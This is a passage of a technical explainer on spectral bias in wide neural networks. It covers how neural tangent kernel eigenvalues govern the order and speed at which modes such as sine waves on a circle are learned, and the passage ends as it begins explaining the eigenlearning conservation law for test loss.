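# Spectral bias in wide neural networks: how kernel eigenvalues predict training dynamics and test loss

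## How training a wide network splits into independent modes

Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn some components of a target function much sooner than others, in an order that depends on the eigenvalues of a kernel. A kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how similar they are. For a very wide network trained by gradient descent, this kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Its eigenvalues determine how fast each component of the training error shrinks. With some further theory, they also predict how the error on unseen inputs depends on the number of training examples.

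We consider supervised regression with n training examples, each an input x paired with a number y. The task is to find a function that predicts y for new inputs. A neural network is a function f(x; θ) built from layers of simple units, where θ stands for all its adjustable weights and biases. The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Wide networks usually have far more parameters than there are training examples, which is called over-parametrization. Many settings of θ then fit the training data exactly, and which one the network reaches depends on the training procedure.

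That procedure is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters, measures the error with a loss function, and repeatedly moves θ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If u is the list of the network's outputs on the n training inputs and y the list of correct values, the squared loss is

L = ½‖u − y‖² = ½ Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ)².

### From parameters to outputs

Following millions of parameters one by one is hopeless, so it helps to ask how the outputs move instead. In the limit of very small steps the parameters obey dθ/dt = −∇L, and the chain rule turns the right-hand side into a sum over training examples:

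dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (uⱼ − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ),

where ∇f(xⱼ) is the gradient of the output at xⱼ with respect to the parameters. A second use of the chain rule gives the motion of the output at any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set:

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(uⱼ − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This K is the NTK. On the training inputs its values form an n × n matrix, also written K, and the equation becomes

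du/dt = −K(u − y).

Suppose the output at xⱼ is too low by 1. A gradient step of size η on that example raises the output at xⱼ by about ηK(xⱼ, xⱼ) and the output at another input x by about ηK(x, xⱼ). Two inputs are similar under this kernel if correcting the output at one also shifts the output at the other. For a linear model f(x) = θ · x, the gradient with respect to θ is x and the kernel is the ordinary inner product x · x′, so training on one input doesn't change the output at an input at right angles to it. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) similarly describes a kernel as encoding the assumption that similar inputs probably have similar target values.

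At every width, the matrix K is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are nonnegative because cᵀKc is the squared length of Σⱼ cⱼ∇f(xⱼ) for any vector c. But the gradients depend on θ, so the empirical NTK, the kernel of an actual finite network at a given moment, changes during training. The equation for u is then no easier to solve than the original problem.

### Why the kernel barely moves at large width

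A network with one hidden layer of m units shows what width does. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the weights aₖ and wₖ start as independent random numbers of order one. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output from growing with width. Differentiating gives

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σₖ [σ(wₖ·x) σ(wₖ·x′) + aₖ² σ′(wₖ·x) σ′(wₖ·x′) x·x′].

This is an average over m independent random units, so as m grows, it converges by the law of large numbers to a value that does not depend on the random draw.

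The same factor keeps the kernel nearly constant during training. The derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is of order 1/√m, so over a fixed training time each weight moves by about that much. Each weight's movement therefore changes the output by only about 1/m, but gradient descent moves of order m weights in a coordinated direction, so the total change is of order one, which is large enough for the network to fit the data. Each term in the average that makes up K changes by only about 1/√m, so K changes by at most that order.

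Jacot and colleagues proved both halves of this for fully connected networks of any depth, letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Their limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed that, for small enough step sizes, the kernel's total change during training is at most of order 1/√width. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, the change shrank faster with width, closer to 1/width. They also found that the gap between a network and its fixed-kernel approximation grows with the size of the dataset, so how wide a network needs to be depends on the amount of data.

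A network with a fixed kernel behaves as a model linear in its parameters,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. It can still be a very nonlinear function of x. The name for training of this kind, the lazy regime, comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who argued that width is not really the cause. Training is lazy if the initial error, multiplied by the second derivative of the network with respect to its parameters, is small compared with the square of the first derivative. Multiplying the output of any smooth model by a constant α raises the second derivative by α and the squared first derivative by α². As long as the initial error stays bounded, a large α is thus enough to make a narrow model lazy too.

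In the opposite case, the feature-learning regime, the hidden representations and the NTK change substantially. Replacing 1/√m by 1/m in the network above produces this regime even at infinite width, because the output is then so small that the weights must move a distance of order one to fit the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the contrast in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move although the loss falls, while with a multiplier of 0.1 they grow and gather around the three directions used by the smaller network. In *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, Karkada (2024) derives that requiring a wide network to train stably and at a useful speed leaves a single free setting, the "richness" of training, and places the two regimes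 at opposite ends of this scale. Many practical networks lie well away from the lazy end, and the case on moving kernels covers how far the predictions hold there.

### The decay law

With K constant, du/dt = −K(u − y) is a linear equation with a textbook solution. The symmetric matrix K has n perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, qₙ of unit length, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Write rᵢ = qᵢ · (u − y) for the part of the residual, the remaining error, that lies along qᵢ. Multiplying the equation by qᵢ gives

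drᵢ/dt = −λᵢrᵢ, hence rᵢ(t) = exp(−λᵢt) rᵢ(0).

Each mode decays at its own rate and none affects any other. The training curve is the sum of their squares,

L(t) = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ(0)² exp(−2λᵢt).

The modes evolve independently only if the loss is squared error and the kernel is fixed. With cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, the kernel still governs how the outputs change, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is no longer proportional to u − y, so the modes interact.

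Take two modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and initial residuals of size 1 each.

| Time t | Residual, λ = 1 | Residual, λ = 0.01 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 95% | 0.45 |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 61% | 0.18 |
| 460 | under 0.001% | 1% | 0.00005 |

The residual falls to 1% of its initial value by t = 4.6 in the high-eigenvalue mode and by t = 460 in the low-eigenvalue mode. The loss therefore drops by half almost at once and then falls very slowly. Someone watching only the loss might conclude at t = 5 that training had nearly finished, even though the network had learned almost none of the low-eigenvalue mode, which makes up half of the target.

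Here, the mode "learned first" is the one whose remaining fraction falls fastest. This mode does not always contribute most to the fall in the loss, because mode i lowers the loss at the rate λᵢrᵢ². If the slow mode in the example began with a residual of 20, it would at first lower the loss four times as fast as the fast mode, even though its residual would shrink a hundred times more slowly in relative terms.

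Real training takes steps of finite size η. Each step multiplies rᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, so after t steps the residual is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ rᵢ(0). This shrinks only if 1 − ηλᵢ lies between −1 and 1. As η grows, the top mode breaks this condition first, so ηλ₁ must stay below 2. (Lee and colleagues need a slightly stricter bound for their theorem, η below 2/(λ₁ + λₙ).) The largest eigenvalue thus limits the speed of all the other modes, and tuning the step size cannot make up for the hundredfold gap between the eigenvalues in the example. There, η = 1 removes the fast mode in a single step but needs 459 steps to bring the slow one down to 1%. Raising η to 1.9, close to the limit, cuts this to 241 steps, but the fast mode then changes sign at every step and takes 44 steps to shrink to 1%.

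A different optimizer can reduce the differences between the modes' training rates. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses an update that rescales the gradient using the network's derivatives and a damping constant μ. In the fixed-kernel setting, this update replaces the rate λᵢ with λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ). With μ = 0.01, the rates in the example become 0.99 and 0.5, which removes most of the bias in training time. The exponential law with rates λᵢ applies specifically to plain gradient descent.

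Finite networks also behave differently from the fixed-kernel model near the step-size limit. With a fixed kernel, the curvature of the loss is constant, and training diverges if the step size η exceeds the limit. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review evidence that deep networks often train at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature hovers around 2/η and the loss fluctuates over short periods but declines on average.

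Jacot and colleagues tested the exponential decay law on 512 handwritten digits. They computed the leading modes of the kernel of a network 10,000 units wide and found eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvalue is much larger than the others because its mode is almost a constant function. By the decay law, cutting a residual to 1% of its initial size should take about 100 units of time in the first mode and about 4,300 in the second. They then chose a target that differed from the network's initial output only along the second mode, so in theory the error should shrink as exp(−0.00108t) and stay in that mode. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks followed this prediction more closely. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernel grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger step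 size.

### Modes on the training set and modes of the input distribution

The vectors qᵢ exist only on the training inputs: each is a list of n numbers, and a new sample of data gives new ones. A theory of test loss needs modes that are functions of any input. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, use the standard definition. If inputs come from a distribution with density p, an eigenfunction φᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ satisfies

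∫ K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λᵢφᵢ(x).

The density is part of the definition. The same network has different eigenfunctions on different input distributions.

The integral that defines the eigenfunctions is an average over random inputs, so we can estimate it from the training set as (1/n) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) φᵢ(xⱼ). Evaluating this estimate at the training inputs shows that the vector (φᵢ(x₁), …, φᵢ(xₙ)) is approximately an eigenvector of the matrix K, with eigenvalue near nλᵢ. From here on, λᵢ means the eigenvalue of the eigenfunction, not of the matrix.

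The factor n is easy to miss when comparing papers. Under the summed loss used above, a mode decays approximately as exp(−nλᵢt). If the loss is instead averaged over examples, every rate is divided by n and the law is exp(−λᵢt) again. Jacot and colleagues average, which is one reason their digit eigenvalues look so small. The choice rescales time and changes the permitted step size, but the order of the modes stays the same.

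The correspondence is approximate. The kernel matrix for n samples has n eigenvalues, while the integral equation usually has infinitely many, so most eigenfunctions have no corresponding eigenvector on a finite sample. Shawe-Taylor and Williams bound the differences between the two spectra in *The Stability of Kernel Principal Components Analysis*.

What happens away from the training inputs follows from the equation for df(x)/dt. If the network starts at zero output and trains until every residual has vanished, it ends at

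f(x) = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) cⱼ, where the coefficients c solve Kc = y.

This is kernel regression without a ridge penalty, a least-squares fit that uses a fixed kernel and passes exactly through the data. (If the network's initial output is random, training ends at the same function plus a random term that is zero at the training points.) A lazy network's final test loss is therefore that of kernel regression, which has a long-standing theory.

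### Three meanings of spectral bias

"Spectral bias" can refer to three easily confused claims about high-eigenvalue modes: that the network learns them first, that they need fewer training examples, and that they are smooth or low-frequency functions.

The order in which the modes are learned follows directly from the exponential law. That law follows from the equation for u when the kernel is fixed, the loss is squared and the optimizer is plain gradient descent, and it holds for any eigenvectors.

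The claim about sample size cannot come from the same equation, because at the end of training every residual on the training set is zero, whatever its eigenvalue, and the remaining error lies between the training points. For example, take four equally spaced points on a circle, at angles 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The functions cos θ and cos 3θ both take the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 there, so training on those points cannot distinguish them. Suppose the kernel depends only on the difference between angles, with eigenvalue 1 for cos θ, 0.01 for cos 3θ, and negligible eigenvalues for the higher frequencies that also match. Kernel regression then weights the two functions in proportion to their eigenvalues and returns about 0.99 cos θ + 0.01 cos 3θ. Four examples are therefore nearly enough if the target is cos θ, but if it is cos 3θ, the learned function is almost completely wrong even though the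 training loss is zero.

The argument is harder for random training sets and general kernels. Bordelon and colleagues use approximations from statistical physics to average the error over possible training sets. They conclude that one more example removes a larger percentage of the error in a high-eigenvalue mode than in a low-eigenvalue one, a difference that the formula for test loss quantifies.

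Whether the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues are smooth depends on the kernel and the inputs. If K(x, x′) depends only on x − x′ and the inputs are spread uniformly, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and the eigenvalue of each is the amount of that frequency in the kernel. *Spectral methods* (2026) gives these two conditions for reading the NTK's spectrum as a list of frequencies. Even under these conditions, the definition of a kernel doesn't require low frequencies to have the largest eigenvalues. Rasmussen and Williams note only that the amounts must eventually fall off fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, cos(10(x − x′)) is a valid kernel whose only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to waves of frequency 10.

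For the usual architectures, the eigenvalues fall with frequency, typically as a power law. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) reports that widening the network shifts the eigenvalues but does not change the exponent of the decay, whereas first passing the inputs through a set of sine waves can flatten the spectrum. The match between high eigenvalues and low frequencies therefore needs to be checked for each network and dataset, as the experiments with sine waves on a circle do.

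On other data, the top modes may have little to do with smoothness. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links them, in linear networks and some others, to shortcut features, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't what the task is about. Such a network would learn the shortcut early because the shortcut has a large eigenvalue, which is also why another network learns a slow wave early.

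## Sine waves on a circle and the order in which frequencies are learned

The easiest way to check whether a network learns slow waves before fast ones is to train it on a sum of waves with known frequencies. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, used ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1,

y(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + ψᵢ), with kᵢ = 5, 10, …, 50

and random phases ψᵢ. They sampled this function at 200 equally spaced points and trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer on the samples. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose activation function is σ(z) = max(0, z). Every 100 steps they took the Fourier transform of the network's output, which gives the amplitude of each frequency in it, and divided the amplitude at kᵢ by the target amplitude Aᵢ. A ratio near 1 means that the network has picked up that wave.

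Averaged over ten runs of 80,000 steps, the ratios rose to 1 in order of frequency, lowest first. The order stayed the same when the amplitudes increased from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, even though the highest frequency then contributed a hundred times as much to the squared loss as the lowest. This agrees with the exponential decay law, in which the fraction of a mode that remains at a given time does not depend on the mode's size. But the experiment is an imperfect test of that law, because the network was of modest width, the inputs lay on an interval rather than a circle, and the optimizer was Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

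Rahaman and colleagues also trained the same network to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits after adding the wave sin(k‖x‖) to the labels, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector. A low-frequency wave worsened the network's best performance on clean labels, but a high-frequency wave had little effect on it because the network fitted the true labels before the noise. With the high-frequency wave, the error on clean labels therefore fell early in training and then rose.

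Xu, Zhang and Xiao independently found the same order and named it the frequency principle. In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), they looked for it in image data. A full Fourier transform in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so they measured frequency only along the direction in which the images vary most. Both fully connected and convolutional networks captured the low frequencies first. But most of the target's power along that direction was at low frequencies, so this experiment, unlike the one with rising amplitudes, does not separate the effect of frequency from that of amplitude.

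Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, report the same low-to-high order for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and attribute it to the smoothness of common activation functions. They contrast it with the Jacobi method, a standard iterative way to solve linear equations, which removes the high-frequency components of the error first, so not all iterative methods reduce low-frequency error first. They also use the principle to explain why networks generalize badly on the parity function, whose value changes whenever any single input bit flips. *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions* (2018) argues that the order holds qualitatively for other losses, including cross-entropy.

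None of this work predicts how much longer a network takes to learn a sine wave of frequency 20 than one of frequency 2. We need the eigenvalues of the kernel to predict that.

### Why the eigenfunctions are waves

Let the inputs be points x = (cos θ, sin θ) spread evenly around the unit circle, and let the network have one hidden layer whose initial weight vectors w point in uniformly random directions. The network's output depends on an input only through the products w · x. Rotating two inputs x and x′ by the same angle changes these products exactly as rotating every w by that angle in the opposite direction would. At infinite width the kernel is an average over all w, and rotating every w doesn't change that average. So the kernel depends only on the angle δ = θ − θ′ between the inputs, and we can write it as K(δ).

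Now apply the kernel to a wave of frequency k, meaning k full oscillations per turn. Since cos k(θ − δ) = cos kθ cos kδ + sin kθ sin kδ,

(1/2π) ∫ K(δ) cos k(θ − δ) dδ = λₖ cos kθ, with λₖ = (1/2π) ∫ K(δ) cos kδ dδ.

The sine term integrates to zero because K(δ) = K(−δ), so the integral equals the original wave multiplied by a constant, which makes the wave an eigenfunction. The same calculation gives sin kθ the same eigenvalue, so each frequency from 1 upwards has two eigenfunctions. Kalvankar (2026) sets out this argument in full in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The argument needs the uniform distribution as well as the symmetry of the weights, because the sine term would not integrate to zero if the integral contained a density that varied around the circle.

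### How fast the eigenvalues fall

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a ReLU network in which only the hidden layer learns. Their kernel has a simple geometric origin. A ReLU has slope 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. With biases that start at zero, a unit is active on x if w lies within 90° of x. The share of units active on both x and x′ is therefore (π − |δ|)/2π. Each of them contributes x · x′ = cos δ through its weights and 1 through its bias. With a factor of ½ from the paper's scaling of the inputs, this gives

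K(δ) = (1/4π)(1 + cos δ)(π − |δ|).

The last factor is a triangular wave, and its Fourier series is

π − |δ| = π/2 + (4/π)(cos δ + cos 3δ/9 + cos 5δ/25 + …).

Apart from the constant it contains only odd frequencies, in amounts proportional to 1/k². Multiplying it by cos δ shifts every frequency up and down by one, which produces the even frequencies. Up to a common factor, then,

λₖ ∝ 1/k² for odd k ≥ 3,

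λₖ ∝ ½[1/(k − 1)² + 1/(k + 1)²] for even k ≥ 2.

Both expressions approach 1/k² as k grows. The decay is slow because the triangular wave has a sharp corner at δ = 0. The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel would fall faster.

The time needed to reduce a mode by a given percentage is proportional to 1/λₖ. The table compares the exact times with the rule that time grows as k², with both scaled so that the time for frequency 2 is 1.

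| Frequency k | Relative eigenvalue | Time, exact | Time if proportional to k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0103 | 54 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 221 | 100 |

The k² rule describes how training time grows at high frequencies, but it is a poor guide to the ratio between a very low frequency and a high one. If gradient descent needs 100 steps to reduce the k = 2 wave to 5% of its initial size, it needs about 22,100 steps for k = 20, while the rule gives 10,000. The rule's estimate is too low because the eigenvalue at k = 2 is the average of 1/1² and 1/3², or 0.556, well above 1/2² = 0.25. At higher frequencies the discrepancy nearly disappears, and the exact ratio between k = 20 and k = 200 is 101. The first few eigenvalues also depend on which layers learn. Kalvankar trains both layers and finds (k² + 3)/(k² − 1)² for even k,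 which raises the ratio between k = 2 and k = 20 from 221 to 307.

### Measured learning times

Basri and colleagues tested the growth law by training networks on one wave at a time, using 1,001 points on the circle, and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. For a network with 4,000 hidden units, this number grew as k to the power 1.94. They then placed the circle at a random orientation in a 30-dimensional space and trained deeper networks only 256 units wide. The exponent was 1.94 with five hidden layers and 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network, in which connections skip over layers. It was 2.34 for a residual network trained with cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover.

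These results support the exponent more than the absolute times, because the researchers multiplied the predicted times by a constant to match the measurements. The networks were also slightly slower than predicted at very low frequencies, because the random initial output mattered more there. For inputs on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the theory predicts that the time grows as k³, and the measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13.

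The eigenvalues also appear in a bound on the error away from the training points. For a pure wave of frequency k, the bound of Basri and colleagues is proportional to k/√n, so doubling the frequency requires four times as many examples for the same guarantee. The bound limits the error but does not predict its actual value.

Depth affects the eigenvalues mainly at low frequencies. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, computed the kernels of deep fully connected networks and found that the eigenvalues again fall as 1/k² at high frequencies, whatever the depth. At low frequencies they fall more slowly for deeper networks, which learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

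### Frequencies that a network without biases cannot learn

If we remove the biases from the network with one hidden layer, the 1 in the factor (1 + cos δ) disappears. The remaining kernel, proportional to cos δ (π − |δ|), contains only frequency 1 and the even frequencies, so every odd frequency from 3 upwards has eigenvalue zero.

A network that sums ReLU units max(0, w · x) can learn cos 20θ on the circle, though slowly, but it can't learn cos 3θ at any width, finite or infinite. Each unit equals (w · x)/2 + |w · x|/2. The first term is a wave of frequency 1, and the second contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite points. Basri and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where gradient descent learned the even frequencies as predicted but made no significant progress on the odd ones from 3 upwards in 1,800 iterations.

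They also showed that a network can fit its training points exactly and still be badly wrong between them. With the hidden layer fixed at random weights and only the output weights fitted, a network of 2,000 units without biases did this on 51 points taken from cos 3θ, which it matched using even frequencies. If the points are equally spaced, for instance, cos 48θ equals cos 3θ at all of them. The kernel matrix for a finite sample therefore has small positive eigenvalues for the odd frequencies, even though the eigenvalues over the whole circle are zero.

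Adding trainable biases or more layers restores the odd frequencies. Basri and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that the kernel of a ten-layer network includes all frequencies even without biases.

### Uneven data

Real data rarely cover the input space evenly. The 2020 paper by Basri and colleagues treats a circle divided into arcs, with a constant density p of training points on each. For the one-hidden-layer kernel, they show that an eigenfunction f with eigenvalue λ satisfies

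f″ = −(p/πλ) f.

On each arc the solution is a sine wave of frequency √(p/(πλ)). A single eigenfunction therefore oscillates faster where the data are denser, and four times the density doubles its frequency. To estimate how long the network needs to learn a wave of frequency k on an arc of density p, we find the eigenfunction with that frequency on the arc. Its eigenvalue is λ = p/(πk²), so the time is proportional to k²/p. For a wave on the whole circle, the paper proves that the number of steps grows no faster than k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle.

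The researchers trained a network on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. In each region, the learning time grew as k², and the median learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. The agreement was weaker on a sphere with one half denser than the other, where density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 produced speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. The researchers attributed this to the experiments being sensitive to sampling.

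Under this law, the network can learn a fast wave before a slow one. If one region is 16 times as dense as another, a wave of frequency 12 in the dense region takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 3 in the sparse region. The network learns any wave of frequency between 3 and 12 in the dense region sooner than that. In an example from Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow part of the target in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the fast part in the dense half. This complicates early stopping, the practice of ending training before the network fits the noise. If the signal is slow and the noise fast, the network will have learned some of the noise where data are plentiful by the time it learns the signal where data are scarce.

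How fast a network learns each frequency depends on the shape of the data as well as their density. Rahaman and colleagues bent the circle into a flower-shaped curve in the plane and kept the target the same function of position along the curve, a sum of waves with frequencies from 20 to 200. The more petals the flower had, the faster the network learned the high frequencies. On a curve with many petals, a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve, so the network can fit a high-frequency target with a low-frequency function of its input.

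The order of learning thus follows the kernel's eigenvalues, which depend on the training data. For data distributed uniformly on a circle, the eigenvalues rank the waves by frequency, at least if the network has biases. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that earlier theory covered only uniform and piecewise constant densities, and proves a low-frequency bias for non-uniform training data more generally.

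### Theorems for networks of finite width

The eigenvalues so far are for an infinitely wide network. Several theorems give the width a finite network needs for these eigenvalues to predict its training, but their guarantees differ considerably.

The 2020 paper by Basri and colleagues proves that for deep ReLU networks the error on the training points follows the decay law to any desired accuracy, if the first and last layers stay fixed and the width exceeds a bound that grows at least as fast as n²⁴. For n = 200 training points, n²⁴ is more than 10⁵⁵, but the network that learned ten sine waves from 200 points had 256 units per layer. Such a large width is clearly not necessary, so the theorem shows that the law holds in the limit of large width but doesn't help in choosing a width.

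Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, asked for less and obtained a more informative result. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, squared loss, plain gradient descent on both layers and inputs on a sphere. Instead of the whole training error they follow only the part of it along the top r eigenfunctions. If λᵣ is the smallest eigenvalue in this group, then after T steps, with high probability,

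error in the top r modes ≤ 2(1 − λᵣ)ᵀ × (target's size in those modes) + ε.

The width this requires is polynomial in T, 1/λᵣ and 1/ε and does not depend on the smaller eigenvalues. A network too narrow to fit all the data can therefore still learn the leading modes, though it needs more width for each further mode. The number of examples must grow as r² and also with the inverse square of the gap between λᵣ and the next distinct eigenvalue. The theorem assumes bounded eigenfunctions and a small multiplier on the network's output, and its only condition on the target is that the labels are bounded. Because the theorem treats the leading modes as a group, the rate it guarantees is that of the slowest mode in the group.

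For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics. These are the counterparts of sine waves, and their degree corresponds to frequency. Cao and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points in ten dimensions to fit a sum of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The network learned them in that order, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. The order was the same for three non-uniform input distributions, for which the harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions.

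This theorem covers only the error at the training points. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, extended the result to the whole input space. They compare the network with an ideal in which both the width and the number of examples are infinite, so that every mode i decays exactly as exp(−λᵢt). Up to logarithmic factors, a width of order T⁴/ε² and a sample of order T²/ε² keep the network close to this ideal until time T. The squared difference in the top k modes is then at most

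ε [(1 − exp(−λₖt))/λₖ]².

The bracket is at most 1/λₖ, so the guarantee is tightest for modes with large eigenvalues. For a fixed T, the width only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples. Earlier theorems that covered training to the end required the width to grow as a higher power of that number.

The drawback is the time limit. Learning the first k modes takes a time T of order 1/λₖ. By then the bracket has grown to nearly 1/λₖ, so keeping the error in those modes below a fixed level also requires ε to shrink as λₖ². Together, these require a width of order λₖ⁻⁸ and a sample size of order λₖ⁻⁶. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², these become k¹⁶ and k¹², so a tenfold increase in frequency would multiply the width needed for the guarantee by 10¹⁶. According to Bowman and Montúfar, the theorem of Cao and colleagues requires an even greater width, of at least order λₖ⁻¹⁴.

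Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers at a fixed depth. It assumes a bounded target, an initialization that sets the output to zero, and a kernel that approaches its infinite-width limit fast enough. The activation function must be twice differentiable, which allows tanh and the sigmoid but rules out ReLU, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to the networks in the circle experiments. It also does not cover late training, when the kernel may adapt to the target.

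### How the picture degrades on the circle

Kalvankar returns to the simplest case, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs on the circle, and separates the effects of finite data, finite width and a kernel that changes during training. For a fixed set of low frequencies, the effects of finite data and finite width are mild. The error from using n random points instead of the full circle shrinks as 1/√n, and the error from using m hidden units with the kernel held fixed shrinks as 1/√m.

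How much data counts as enough still depends on the frequency. In the thesis, random sampling changes the expected strength of the kernel on mode k from λₖ to

(1 − 1/n)λₖ + K(0)/n, with K(0) = 3/2.

The last term arises because each training point is also paired with itself. With 200 points it equals 0.0075, which is about a tenth of the eigenvalue at k = 2 (0.079) but roughly 30 times the eigenvalue at k = 20. The term falls below the eigenvalue at k = 20 only beyond about 5,800 points. With fewer points, a sampled fast wave overlaps noticeably with slower ones, and its early decay is a poor guide to its own eigenvalue.

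The fixed-kernel description fails once the kernel can change during training. In the thesis's experiments, narrow networks reached a lower loss by strengthening the kernel at the lowest frequencies, which reinforced the low-frequency bias. The kernel's eigenfunctions came no closer to pure waves. Kalvankar leaves a theory of training with a changing kernel as the main open problem.

### Networks with little or no bias towards simple functions

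The networks on the circle all used ReLUs, and *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) argues that not all network designs prefer simple functions. Its inputs are strings of d signs, each +1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. The eigenfunctions are then products of some of the signs, and the number of factors, called the degree, takes the place of frequency. Parity is the product of all d signs and has the highest degree.

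They first sampled 10,000 random networks with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and recorded which true-or-false function each one computed before training. With ReLUs, a single function made up more than 10% of the sample. With erf, an S-shaped activation, repeated functions became rarer as the variance of the initial weights increased, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

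The eigenvalues account for the difference. In the ReLU case, constant functions carry more than 80% of the variance of a random wide network. For an erf network with 32 layers, a weight variance of 4 and no biases, the even degrees have eigenvalue zero and all odd degrees have the same eigenvalue. A random network of this kind is therefore equally likely to compute any odd function.

These eigenvalues belong to the conjugate kernel, which is related to the NTK and governs training when only the last layer is trained. In that setting, equal eigenvalues mean that gradient descent learns the odd degrees at the same rate. The sampling experiment used untrained networks, so it does not show that the order of learning disappears when all layers are trained.

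Yang and Salman prove that a weak form of the bias always holds for both kernels on such inputs. The eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. Changing the activation, depth or weight variance can therefore even out the eigenvalues within either sequence but cannot reverse their order. The theorem does not order even degrees relative to odd ones, so an odd degree may have a larger eigenvalue than a lower even degree. In erf networks without bias terms, for example, degree 1 has a larger eigenvalue than the constant function, which has degree 0.

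## Ten points on a ring and the formula for test loss

A lazy network's final test loss is the same as kernel regression's, so predicting it requires knowing how much of each eigenfunction kernel regression recovers from n examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021, later revised) starts with a problem small enough to show in full.

The inputs are ten equally spaced points on a circle. There are only ten independent functions on ten points, so a kernel that depends on the angle between inputs has ten eigenfunctions: the constant, a cosine and a sine for each frequency from 1 to 4, and a wave of frequency 5 that changes sign from each point to the next. The researchers picked n of the ten points as the training set and took one eigenfunction φ as the target. They trained on its values at those n points and compared the learned function f̂ with φ on the whole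 ring. Their measure is the learnability of φ,

L(φ) = the average of φ(x) f̂(x) over all inputs,

where φ is scaled so that the average of φ² is 1. The learnability is 1 if f̂ contains φ at full strength and 0 if it contains none of it. Using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target, with the same training points, gives ten separate learning problems.

For kernel regression with the NTK, the ten learnabilities added up to exactly n, whatever the activation function and number of hidden layers. For trained wide networks, they added up to approximately n. Changing the architecture changes how this total is divided among the eigenfunctions but cannot increase it.

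In the earlier example with four points on a circle, the learnabilities of cos θ and cos 3θ are 0.99 and 0.01. They add up to 1 because the four points fix only one coefficient for the pair.

### Why the learnabilities add up to n

Simon and colleagues prove this as a conservation law. For any training set with an invertible kernel matrix, and for any complete set of orthogonal functions, the learnabilities sum to n if the ridge δ is zero and to less than n if δ is positive.

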